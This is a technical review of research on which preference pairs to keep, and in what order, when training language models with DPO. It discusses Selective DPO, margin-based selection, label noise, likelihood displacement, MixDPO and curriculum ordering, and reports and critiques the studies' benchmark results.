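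The capacity explanation predicts this pattern, but fitting a parabola is a poor way to detect it. A downward-opening parabola always has a peak, even if the data never falls. Suppose the win rate climbs steadily over the first quarter of the data and then stays flat. The best-fitting parabola peaks at 65% of the data. If the climb lasts for the first half instead, the peak moves to 77%. Neither case includes any harmful pairs. A later peak for the 14B model could therefore mean that it can train on more hard pairs before its win rate falls, or only that its win rate kept rising for longer at the start.

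The sorted runs on other models show a real fall, so the peaks are probably not pure artifacts, but their positions are much less certain. The difference between 64% and 81% is only about 1,200 pairs, or 19 updates at the batch size used in the earlier sorted runs on this dataset. Training each model size on several fixed shares of the data and comparing the finished models would be more convincing.

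Even if the best share of pairs to keep does grow with model size, label noise could explain it. Each model size has its own difficulty ranking, and a larger model may be better at ranking mislabeled pairs as the hardest. More useful pairs would then come before the harmful ones.

Gao and colleagues also found that pairs easy for a small model are usually easy for a larger one, and that pairs hard for a large model are usually hard for a smaller one. We would expect this if capacity grows with model size, but a mislabeled pair should also be hard for models of every size.

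They then trained a 7B model using a ranking from a 3B model. This helped, but slightly less than the 7B model's own ranking, which suggests that difficulty depends partly on the model.

Other evidence suggests that a small model's ranking carries over quite well to other models. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found a strong correlation between the implicit reward margins of 1B and 3B Llama models. They combined margins from a 3B model with scores from an external reward model and kept the 10% of UltraFeedback pairs that looked clearest on both. Training on this subset raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate to 26.0%, compared with 18.0% for the full data. On Qwen2.5-14B the two were almost equal, at 50.2% and 50.0%, although the subset's raw win rate was about 3 points higher.

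### Hard to learn or wrong to learn

Deng and colleagues also challenge the idea that the hardest pairs are difficult to learn. They used a small model's implicit reward margins to select sets of 2,000 pairs, then trained a Llama-3.2-3B model on each set. The table gives the win rates, judged by GPT-4, on Reddit summaries, a dialogue dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the original AlpacaEval. The models tested on AlpacaEval were trained on UltraFeedback.

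| Training pairs | Summaries | Dialogue | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Margins near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Gao and colleagues' measure ranks both near-zero and negative pairs among the hardest, because both have a high validation loss. But training on near-zero pairs lowered performance by 3 to 6 points compared with random pairs, while training on the most negative pairs lowered it by 27 to 52 points.

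The training loss stayed high on the near-zero pairs, but on the most negative pairs it fell about as fast as on the most positive ones. Pairs that exceed a model's capacity should be slow to learn, but the model learned the most negative pairs quickly and got worse. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that these preferences are noisy and harmful.

Gao and colleagues could reply that a model can fit a label without understanding it. A model that can't add 15-digit numbers might still fit the pair through a surface feature, such as the use of commas, and then apply that feature where it doesn't belong. The fast drop in loss therefore weakens the capacity explanation but doesn't disprove it.

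It may also help to explain why the label-swapping test failed. If the most negative pairs are consistently mislabeled, swapping their labels should help. But Gao and colleagues swapped the labels of the whole hardest 40%, which probably included near ties and correctly labeled math problems along with the mislabeled pairs.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using influence scores in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025). A pair's influence is the dot product of its gradient and the average gradient on a validation set, so it is high when an update on that pair also improves the model's performance on the validation pairs. They split 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models, of 0.6 and about 1 billion parameters, on each third.

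On the lowest-influence third, training loss fell as usual, but loss on held-out pairs rose and their average margin became negative. The models had again fit pairs that made them worse. Influence correlated with the implicit reward margin at about 0.67 on the Llama model, so many of these pairs would also count as hard by margin. Zhang and colleagues think they are probably noisy or ambiguous.

They also found that training on the highest third eventually led to overfitting, so their selection method keeps pairs from the middle and drops both extremes. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, keep the easiest pairs.

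The selected pairs varied between models, and overlapped more within one model family than between families. Zhang and colleagues therefore agree that a pair's value depends on the model, even though they attribute the harm to noise. The dropped pairs still had some value, since Llama-3.1-8B trained on them alone beat its SFT version in 61% to 64% of comparisons on three tests. Training on the selected pairs instead raised this to between 84% and 87%.

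Noise can also justify dropping hard pairs, for reasons unrelated to the model's capacity. Deng and colleagues show mathematically that random label errors shrink the learned rewards toward zero. Suppose the true reward difference is 2, so raters should pick the better response 88% of the time. If a fifth of the labels are then flipped at random, the better response is marked as preferred only 73% of the time, and fitting a Bradley-Terry model gives a difference of about 1. Selecting pairs with wide margins pushes the estimate back up, because these pairs are less likely to have reversed labels and because random error has often widened their margins.

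Two other studies give more support to the capacity explanation. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues assumed a perfect reward model to isolate the effect of difficulty. Pairs with a wide reward gap still trained better models than pairs with a narrow one, particularly when the base model was small. Wrong labels can't explain that result. But the study measured difficulty by reward gap instead of validation loss, and hard pairs could teach less than easy ones without harming the model.

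Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, looked at difficult prompts instead of difficult pairs. They had a model answer each UltraFeedback prompt ten times and treated a low average reward as a sign of difficulty. They then trained on the hardest quarter of the prompts, or on an equal number drawn from the rest, using the best and worst of five sampled responses as the pair. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

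| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

The hard prompts improved all three models, but they helped the two weaker ones less than easier prompts did. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, hard and easier prompts helped nearly equally. This model is the same size as the Tulu model, so if capacity explains the result, capacity must include what a model has already learned, not just its number of parameters.

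Adding the hardest quarter of prompts to the rest slightly lowered the final win rates of the two weaker models. Keeping only the easiest 30% of prompts raised Tulu's length-controlled win rate from 34.4% to 38.9% and Mistral's from 29.2% to 31.4%.

Xiao and colleagues also tried improving the chosen responses for the hard prompts, taking them either from 20 samples instead of 5 or from a 70B model. Neither approach improved on ordinary training. They infer that the obstacle is the model's capacity, not the quality of the chosen responses. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a 70B model's answers may be harder for an 8B model to learn from. The reward model might also be less reliable on difficult prompts, which would reintroduce label noise.

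Each explanation probably holds for some of the pairs. Skill seems to matter more near the start of the tail, and bad or contradictory labels near the end.

### Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues turn their argument into a method called Selective DPO, which has three steps:

1. Split the dataset in half at random and train a scoring model on each half with the ordinary DPO loss. Do this three times to get six scoring models.
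2. Compute each pair's loss under the three scoring models that did not train on it, average the results and rank the pairs from lowest to highest.
3. Keep the easiest 50% and train a fresh copy of the SFT model on them in that order, using the unchanged DPO loss.

The method filters the data and applies a curriculum to what is left. Developers have to tune the 50% cutoff, because keeping too few pairs limits the model to the easiest ones, and keeping too many brings back the hardest pairs, which are harmful. More scoring models improve the ranking, but six seemed a good compromise between ranking quality and compute.

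The next table shows results on UltraFeedback. The AlpacaEval 2 columns give the length-controlled win rate first and the raw one second. WPO, like SimPO, is a variant of DPO with a modified loss.

| Method | Mistral-7B: AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B: Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4% / 6.2% | 1.3% | 6.2% / 4.6% | 3.3% |
| DPO | 15.1% / 12.5% | 10.4% | 18.2% / 15.5% | 15.9% |
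| SimPO | 21.5% / 20.8% | 16.6% | 22.0% / 20.3% | 23.4% |
| WPO | 24.4% / 23.7% | 16.7% | 23.1% / 22.2% | 23.1% |
| Selective DPO | 27.1% / 28.9% | 17.0% | 24.9% / 25.3% | 24.1% |

Using half of the data and the original loss, Selective DPO beat every other method on both models. Its lead over plain DPO was large, but it beat WPO and SimPO on Arena-Hard by a point or less. On MT-Bench, it scored 7.4 with Mistral-7B and 8.0 with Llama-3-8B, compared with 7.3 and 7.7 for DPO.

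The abstract reports gains of 9% to 16% over DPO, which are gains in raw win rate. The length-controlled gains are 12.0 points on Mistral-7B and 6.7 on Llama-3-8B. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favor longer responses, possibly because of a bias in the data, and leave this to future work. The same tendency appears on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, where Selective DPO beat SimPO and WPO on raw win rate but only roughly matched them after correcting for the judge's bias toward longer responses.

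The comparison has two other weaknesses. The DPO scores come from Meng and colleagues' earlier paper, so the training runs may differ in more than the choice of pairs. Gao and colleagues also chose the 50% cutoff after seeing the sorted runs' results on the same AlpacaEval 2 prompts. That choice probably explains only a small part of the gain, because the judge was different and the method also beat DPO on Arena-Hard.

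A larger concern is what the model loses along with the hard pairs. Gao and colleagues tested the finished models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems:

| Model | SFT only | DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.7% | 30.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.4% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.6% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.9% | 44.4% | 43.7% |

Selective DPO scored below plain DPO on all four models, and its score on Mistral-7B was less than half of plain DPO's. Gao and colleagues give two reasons for the Mistral result. Math problems are often among the hard pairs that the method removes, and the model often gave the right answer in a chatty style that the automatic grader did not accept.

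Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral's score from 14.5% to 28.6%. Some of the pairs just past the cutoff were evidently useful for math, or at least for answering in the required format, even if they did not help with chat. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also finds that difficult pairs train worse models under the ordinary DPO loss, but argues that models can still learn useful information from them if developers handle them differently.

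## The case for keeping the hard pairs

Selective DPO drops half of the data, including the pairs that some other researchers most want to keep. Qi and colleagues train only on the hardest 10% of pairs by implicit reward margin, because they expect the model to learn the most from them. Pang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, blame the DPO loss for the harm that hard pairs do, and train on those pairs with a different loss. They measure difficulty by the gap in a judge's ratings, so their hard pairs may not be the ones that Qi and colleagues select.

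### Choosing pairs by the smallest margin

An earlier version of the idea aimed to reduce the number of labels needed. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) studied training in rounds that each require newly labeled pairs. They found that labeling pairs with small implicit reward margins generally worked better than labeling those with large margins or a random sample. Before a pair is labeled, nobody knows which response will be chosen, so its margin has a size but no sign. A small margin then means that the model assigns the two responses similar implicit rewards, so the label adds new information.

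Qi and colleagues apply the idea to pairs that already have labels:

1. Compute each pair's implicit reward margin, using a Llama-3-8B model that has been through preference training and its SFT checkpoint.
2. Rank the pairs from the lowest margin to the highest.
3. Keep the lowest 10% and train a separate model on them.

Unlike Selective DPO, this method doesn't require training any scoring models if a suitable pair of models already exists. On the 77,000-pair Skywork dataset, scoring, selection and training took 83 minutes in total, compared with 126 minutes for training on every pair. Training on a tenth of the pairs should take only about 13 minutes, so scoring probably took most of the other 70 minutes. Developers can reuse the scores for later runs.

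### The gradient and entropy arguments

Qi and colleagues give two theoretical reasons for preferring small margins. One is the weight $\sigma(-m)$ in the DPO gradient, which is larger for smaller margins. The other is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If $p = \sigma(m)$ is the probability that the scoring model gives to the label, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

It is highest at $p = 0.5$, where the margin is zero and the label provides one full bit of information.

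| Margin $m$ | Gradient weight | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.13 bits |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.53 bits |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 bits |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.53 bits |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.13 bits |

The two arguments agree for positive margins but conflict for negative ones, because the weight keeps rising as the margin drops below zero, while the entropy falls. Qi and colleagues note that the weight approaches 1 for very negative margins, but they call such margins undesirable because they indicate an inverted preference. They then limit the argument to margins of zero or more, where the weight is highest at zero.

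Their ranking has no such limit. A footnote in the paper confirms that it uses the signed margin, so a pair at −4 comes before a pair at −2, and both come before a pair at zero. If the scoring model disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, the selected 10% will consist entirely of pairs with negative margins and include none of the near-zero pairs that the theory recommends.

Disagreement on that scale would not be unusual. In the SamS experiments, a Pythia model trained with plain DPO misordered about 36% of held-out human preferences. The ranking therefore probably favors pairs that the scoring model orders opposite to the label by a wide margin. Some of these disagreements will be model errors that training could correct, and others will be labeling errors.

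The gradient argument also describes a different model from the one Qi and colleagues train. The weights it gives to pairs come from the scoring model, but the new model starts with the same weight on every pair, whatever its rank. The selected pairs can produce larger gradients only later in training, and only if the new model's margins come to resemble the scoring model's.

### Results on four datasets

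For the DPO experiments, Qi and colleagues trained an 8B Tulu 3 model that had been through SFT. SHP contains human preferences, and the other three datasets are synthetic. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the length-controlled figure first and the raw figure second:

| Dataset | Smallest margins, 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92% / 16.74% | 16.58% / 15.49% | 17.84% / 16.52% |
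| Skywork | 20.56% / 19.38% | 19.60% / 18.57% | 18.13% / 17.54% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41% / 19.52% | 17.53% / 17.49% | 18.44% / 16.82% |
| RLHFlow | 19.85% / 19.44% | 18.57% / 18.13% | 18.74% / 17.93% |

The selected pairs beat the full dataset in seven of the eight comparisons. But a random 10% did almost as well as the full dataset on RLHFlow and better on Skywork. Much of the apparent efficiency is therefore unrelated to difficulty. Either these datasets are highly redundant or the training settings suited a short run better than a long one.

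The comparison with the random subset tests the selection rule better. The selected pairs lead by 0.9 to 1.3 points on length-controlled win rate. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 18% is about 1.4 points, so no single lead is convincing, although all eight comparisons favor the selected pairs.

Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on the same subsets, starting from Gemma-2-2B, and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better response the higher score. Each cell lists the accuracy in percent after training on the pairs with the smallest margins, a random 10% of pairs, and all pairs, in that order.

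| Dataset | Overall | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 / 68.8 / 70.1 | 63.4 / 51.6 / 60.4 | 55.3 / 55.9 / 56.2 |
| Skywork | 75.9 / 71.9 / 78.1 | 77.9 / 64.3 / 68.9 | 61.4 / 63.4 / 83.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 / 70.2 / 73.9 | 64.3 / 59.8 / 60.3 | 69.0 / 68.9 / 70.6 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 / 73.9 / 75.6 | 71.0 / 69.4 / 71.3 | 69.9 / 75.6 / 77.2 |

The evidence that selection beats a random subset is stronger here, with overall leads of 1.3 to 4 points. The gains are largest on Chat-Hard, the section with difficult chat comparisons. There, the selected pairs beat the random ones by 12 points on SHP and nearly 14 on Skywork, which supports the idea that models learn fine distinctions from hard pairs.

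The results on reasoning were the opposite. Models trained on the selected pairs scored lower than models trained on the full dataset for all four datasets, by 22 points on Skywork, and lower than models trained on random pairs for three. Selective DPO, which keeps the easiest pairs instead, also did worse on math. Removing 90% or 50% of the data seems to weaken a model's reasoning somewhat, whether the pairs removed are easy or hard.

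Qi and colleagues write that their 10% subset beat the full data in over 67.5% of cases. In the published reward-model results, it did so in 11 of 20 cases (55%), counting the overall scores.

### What the hardest 5% suggests

A test of different subset sizes on SHP gives some evidence about the negative margins. The reward model's overall accuracy was 62.8% with the lowest 5% of margins, 70.6% with the lowest 10%, and 71.1% with the lowest 15%. It then fell slightly, to 69.9% with half of the data.

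A lack of data alone is unlikely to explain the poor result at 5%. That subset of SHP has about 19,000 pairs, while a random 10% of UltraFeedback, only about 6,100 pairs, gave an accuracy of 70.2%. However, the datasets differ, and there is no random 5% of SHP for comparison. A ranking that puts mislabeled pairs first would produce this pattern, because the first 5% would contain many bad labels and the next 5% would add more useful pairs.

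Response length explains part of the benefit. The selected Skywork pairs are about 7% longer than average, perhaps because long responses can reach more extreme margins. Choosing the longest 10% of pairs raised reward-model accuracy from 71.9% to 73.0%, more than a quarter of the gain from choosing by margin, which reached 75.9%. Dividing each response's reward by its length before ranking lowered the margin result to 74.2%, still higher than choosing by length alone.

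The choice of scoring model mattered less. Replacing the Llama models with a Gemma or Tulu pair changed the accuracy on Skywork by about a point.

### Small margins without the sign

Ranking pairs by the absolute size of the margin would be closer to the theory. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares signed and absolute margins as part of a different score, the reward gap minus the implicit margin. This score is high when the reward model rates the two responses far apart but the language model's implicit margin is still small.

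They calculate the implicit margin as SimPO does, from the average log-probability per token under the model they are about to train, because DPO's margin would be zero before training. Their measure therefore differs somewhat from the one Qi and colleagues use.

Using signed margins can make a mislabeled pair look like excellent training data. In one of their examples, the reward model prefers an incorrect answer by 6.2 points, while the language model prefers the correct one by 5.5. The signed score is $6.2 - (-5.5) = 11.7$, nearly seven times the dataset's average. With absolute values, the score is $6.2 - 5.5 = 0.7$, below the average of about 1.3.

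Huang, Wu and colleagues then took the top 10% of pairs under each version and asked GPT-4 to judge them again. It agreed with the labels notably less often on the pairs chosen with signed margins. The same problem should affect Qi and colleagues' ranking, perhaps more severely, because it uses the signed margin alone.

Huang, Wu and colleagues used the version with absolute values to select 40% of the pairs, about 24,000, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on them with the SimPO loss. This selection beat a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points in win rate on Arena-Hard. They report that selecting by a small absolute margin alone also helped, though less than the combined score.

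A theorem supports this in a simplified setting where the true rewards are known. Always training on the pair whose current margin is furthest from its true margin takes less than half as many updates as uniform sampling to reduce the error by the same amount. This is a stronger argument for hard pairs than the size of their gradients, but it assumes that no labels are wrong, and wrong labels are the main objection to training on those pairs.

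Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between implicit margins and an outside reward model's margins on UltraFeedback. Many pairs should therefore have responses that differ clearly in quality but that the model has not learned to separate. A small implicit margin can identify these pairs, and a wide reward gap gives some assurance that their labels are right.

The case for keeping hard pairs under DPO is weaker if "hard" means a small reward gap. Wibisono and colleagues found that training on the easiest 20% of pairs by reward gap often matched or beat training on the full dataset, and that easy pairs kept their advantage when the reward estimates were noisy. Pang and colleagues start from a similar finding about DPO and ask whether a different loss could make the remaining pairs useful.

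### When both responses become less probable

Their explanation starts from the fact that the DPO loss can fall even while both responses become less probable. Suppose the chosen response's log-probability drops from −120 to −125, and the rejected one's drops from −115 to −140. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (-5 + 25) = 2$ and the loss is 0.13, the same as if the chosen response's log-probability had risen by 8 and the rejected one's had fallen by 12.

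*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) shows that DPO can also make both chosen and rejected responses much less probable on test data, so displacement is not limited to the training pairs.

When training lowers the probability of the chosen response, whether this does harm depends on which responses become more probable instead. A shift toward paraphrases of the chosen response is harmless, but Razin and colleagues showed that the probability can also go to responses with the opposite meaning. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose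 probability rose the most.

They trace this to how the model represents the words. DPO moves the model along the difference between the vectors for the chosen and rejected words. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other largely cancels the part that represents it, and what remains can point toward "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a score called CHES:

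$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the chosen and rejected responses. The first term is large when the two sums are long and point in similar directions. When Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores. In the lowest-scoring group, it rose. Similarity in wording, measured by edit distance, did not predict displacement.

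The effect can be serious in safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, with pairs of the model's own answers. For most prompts, both answers were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the chosen refusals to harmful answers.

Razin and colleagues solved this problem better by dropping pairs than by changing the loss. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate more than training on all the pairs with an SFT term added to the DPO loss. They also suggest that displacement may often be harmless in ordinary chat training, the setting Pang and colleagues study.

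### MixDPO

Pang and colleagues first tested DPO on pairs with different rating gaps. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by gap and trained a separate Llama-3-8B model on 5,000 pairs from each group. Both AlpacaEval 2 win rates fell as the gap narrowed. On the narrow-gap pairs, the training loss fell more slowly and the model ordered fewer pairs correctly. These results agree with the single-pair runs in the Curri-DPO experiments.

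Their method, MixDPO, therefore uses two losses. If the rating gap of a pair is at least 0.5, it uses the ordinary DPO loss. If the gap is smaller, it uses the SFT loss on the chosen response:

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\,|\,x,\,y_{w,<t})$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response, and each term is the model's log-probability for the next token given the prompt and the tokens so far. The loss does not include the rejected response, so training can reduce the loss only by making the chosen responses more probable. On UltraFeedback, training starts with DPO on about 54,000 pairs, sorted from the widest gap to the narrowest, and ends with SFT on the remaining 7,387.

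Those 7,387 pairs appear to be exact ties. Pang and colleagues describe 0.5 as the smallest nonzero difference between ratings, so a pair with a gap below 0.5 must have a gap of zero. Their five printed examples of the smallest gaps all have equal ratings. In one, the two responses differ only in whether someone adds ideas "into" or "to" a brainstorming session. In another, the prompt is "Hello! How have you been?", and one response explains that an AI has no feelings while the other says it is doing well.

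When two responses have equal ratings, the ratings give no reason to call one of them chosen. MixDPO uses SFT on these pairs, training the model to imitate one response without comparing it to the other, so it doesn't recover a subtle preference from them. The other response would probably have worked about as well.

DPO, by contrast, has to treat the arbitrary label on a tied pair as a real preference, and it evidently gains little from such pairs. Pang and colleagues tested DPO on sets of 2,000 pairs with equal ratings. On Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7% to 2.7% with high-quality pairs and 2.9% with low-quality ones. Mistral-7B improved slightly, from 2.4% to 4.2% and 3.3% respectively.

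### What MixDPO gains, and where it loses

Pang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge for all three main benchmarks. The AlpacaEval 2 columns give the length-controlled win rate first and the raw win rate second.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B: Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B: AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.73% / 10.19% | 3.9% | 2.39% / 1.24% | 3.0% |
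| DPO | 9.37% / 16.77% | 20.4% | 5.14% / 4.72% | 10.0% |
| SimPO | 6.77% / 14.04% | 20.2% | 4.30% / 5.47% | 11.2% |
| MixDPO | 14.42% / 36.65% | 16.6% | 7.67% / 6.71% | 10.2% |

On AlpacaEval 2, MixDPO beat plain DPO by 5 points after length correction on Llama-3-8B and by 2.5 points on Mistral-7B. Its MT-Bench scores were also slightly higher, at 6.17 compared with 5.94 on Llama-3-8B and 5.55 compared with 5.14 on Mistral-7B.

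The Arena-Hard results do not support the claim that MixDPO consistently beats the other methods. On Llama-3-8B, MixDPO scored 3.8 points below plain DPO, and six of the nine competing methods did better than MixDPO. The large difference between its two AlpacaEval win rates on the same model suggests that its answers are long.

MixDPO did better on grade-school math, where dropping the hard pairs had hurt performance. On Mistral-7B, plain DPO lowered the GSM8K score from 38.5% to 30.5%, while MixDPO left it at 38.5%. On Llama-3-8B, DPO raised the score from 47.5% to 52.5%, and MixDPO raised it to 54.0%. All the scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of about 200 problems, so the 1.5-point difference on Llama is negligible, but the 8-point difference on Mistral is more substantial.

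### SFT on the ties compared with dropping them

MixDPO sorts the pairs, removes the ties from DPO training and adds an SFT stage, and its lead over plain DPO could come from any of these changes. The most relevant comparison is with the same DPO stage without the SFT stage, which drops the ties entirely.

Pang and colleagues report that the SFT stage notably raised the length-controlled win rate on Llama-3-8B without substantially reducing the raw win rate. Most of the improvement in raw win rate must therefore come from the earlier stage. The SFT stage seems to help mainly by shortening the answers, as Pang and colleagues also say.

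This comparison supports adding a short SFT stage after DPO, but not necessarily using hard pairs in it. Chosen responses from the easy pairs, or a separate set of good answers, might have had the same effect. An experiment with an equal number of those responses would settle the question.

The results are also sensitive to the number of pairs in the SFT stage. Pang and colleagues raised the gap threshold on Llama-3-8B, which moved more pairs from DPO to SFT. The batch size of 128 determines the number of updates.

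| Gap threshold | Pairs in SFT stage | SFT updates | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,387 | 58 | 14.42% | 36.65% |
| 1.0 | 18,653 | 146 | 6.48% | 25.47% |
| 1.5 | 30,653 | 239 | 3.80% | 2.61% |

At a threshold of 1.0, the length-controlled win rate was already below plain DPO's 9.37%. At 1.5, with half of the data in the SFT stage, the length-controlled win rate was back to its level before preference training, and the raw win rate was far below its own starting level.

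Too much SFT on UltraFeedback seems to be harmful. When Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with SFT alone on all the chosen responses, its length-controlled win rate fell from 3.73% to 0.27%. They suggest that these responses are good enough for comparisons but not for imitation. A long SFT stage may therefore undo what the model learned from DPO, while one of 58 updates corrects DPO's excesses. The higher thresholds also remove useful pairs from DPO, so the test does not separate the effect of losing those pairs from the effect of more SFT.

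To show that MixDPO can cope with inaccurate ratings, Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next-hardest tenth, so that DPO trained on the ties and SFT trained on pairs with a small but real gap. The length-controlled win rate dropped from 14.42% to 8.72%, slightly below plain DPO. It therefore matters which pairs go to which loss, although the test can't show whether the drop came from DPO on the ties or from SFT on the other pairs.

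Other measures of difficulty also did worse. When Pang and colleagues sorted the pairs by a reward model's scores instead of the ratings, the length-controlled win rate was 7.05%. Sorting by the distance between the two responses' embeddings gave 8.75%. Both runs used a learning rate ten times lower than the main run's, which may account for some of the difference.

### Whether displacement is the reason

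Pang and colleagues argue that near ties do harm under DPO because the two responses are similar, which causes likelihood displacement. Their own measurements cast doubt on this explanation. The rating gap correlated negatively with the distance between the two responses' embeddings, so pairs with narrow gaps tended to be further apart, not closer together as their explanation would require. Pang and colleagues attribute this result to the limits of the embedding model.

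That may be right, since Razin and colleagues also found that a simpler comparison of internal vectors did not predict displacement. But responses with equal ratings can still be dissimilar, like the two answers to "How have you been?" One of those answers could become more probable and the other less so without the cancellation that affected "No" and "Never".

Pang and colleagues also tried four remedies for displacement on Llama-3-8B. Three change the DPO loss on every pair, and the fourth drops the pairs with high CHES scores, keeping 50% or 90% of the data. The resulting length-controlled win rates ranged from 4.3% to 8.1%, below plain DPO's 9.37%. If displacement were the main problem, at least one of these remedies should have helped, unless they were poorly tuned. Arbitrary labels are a simpler explanation for the harm, because DPO has to push two equally good responses apart and SFT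 does not.

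## Does the order itself help?

Most of the gains credited to easy-to-hard schedules come from comparisons that changed more than the order. Curri-DPO trained on three pairs per prompt where its baseline had one, split the training into rounds, and replaced the reference model after each round. Curriculum-DPO and Selective DPO also leave out the hardest pairs. A few studies come close to isolating the order, which requires training two models on the same pairs, with the same stages and the same treatment of the reference model, and varying only the sequence.

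Older work on image classifiers gives some reason to doubt that order helps. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur tried thousands of orderings and found that random order did at least as well as easy-first or hard-first order on standard benchmarks. Easy-first order did help when training time was short or the labels were noisy. Preference training often meets both conditions, since it usually makes only a few passes over data that contain labeling errors, so this result doesn't settle the question for DPO.

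### Curri-DPO, one change at a time

Pattnaik and colleagues trained several partial versions of Curri-DPO, which makes it possible to add its components one by one. All the runs below use the same three pairs per prompt, (R1,R4), (R1,R3) and (R1,R2). These are the results for Zephyr-7B:

| Training | MT-Bench | Vicuna | WizardLM | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, fixed reference | 6.91 | 84.3% | 74.7% | 79.3% |
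| Ordered in one run, fixed reference | 7.04 | 74.6% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Ordered in rounds, fixed reference | 6.94 | 85.0% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Ordered in rounds, updated reference | 7.43 | 90.7% | 87.1% | 87.9% |

Ordering alone raised the MT-Bench score by 0.13 but lowered all three win rates, including a drop of almost 10 points on Vicuna. Splitting the ordered run into rounds raised the win rates by 6 to 10 points and slightly lowered the MT-Bench score. Updating the reference model then improved all four results.

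The same runs with Mistral-7B, trained on OpenAssistant, give a similar picture:

| Training | MT-Bench | Vicuna | WizardLM | OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, fixed reference | 5.44 | 73.7% | 65.2% | 62.4% |
| Ordered in one run, fixed reference | 5.39 | 69.1% | 66.6% | 67.5% |
| Ordered in rounds, fixed reference | 5.36 | 71.2% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| Ordered in rounds, updated reference | 5.71 | 70.9% | 81.8% | 75.9% |

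Here, ordering alone helped on two tests and hurt on two. Updating the reference model again made the largest difference, adding nearly 14 points on WizardLM.

Only the first two rows of each table test order by itself, and that comparison has two problems. Pattnaik and colleagues describe the shuffled run as three epochs on the pooled pairs, and each round of Curri-DPO as one epoch on a single set of pairs. Taken literally, the shuffled model was trained on every pair three times and the Curri-DPO model only once. They also write in the methods that the one-run version was trained on the pairs from easy to hard, but in the results they describe the same rows as randomly batched, so it's possible that neither run was ordered.

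A more important gap is that no shuffled run updates the reference model, so we can't tell whether the gain from updating depends on the easy-to-hard order or would appear with any three batches of pairs. Because updating lets the model move further from the SFT model, it might act mainly as additional training.

The runs ordered by log-probability are a partial substitute, because they use the same pairs in a different order. With Mistral-7B, updating the reference in these runs raised the win rate from 66.8% to 79.4% on WizardLM and from 63.3% to 73.1% on OpenAssistant. These gains are about as large as those with the human ratings. With Zephyr-7B, updating raised all three win rates but lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.36 to 7.01. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on sorting by reward gap.

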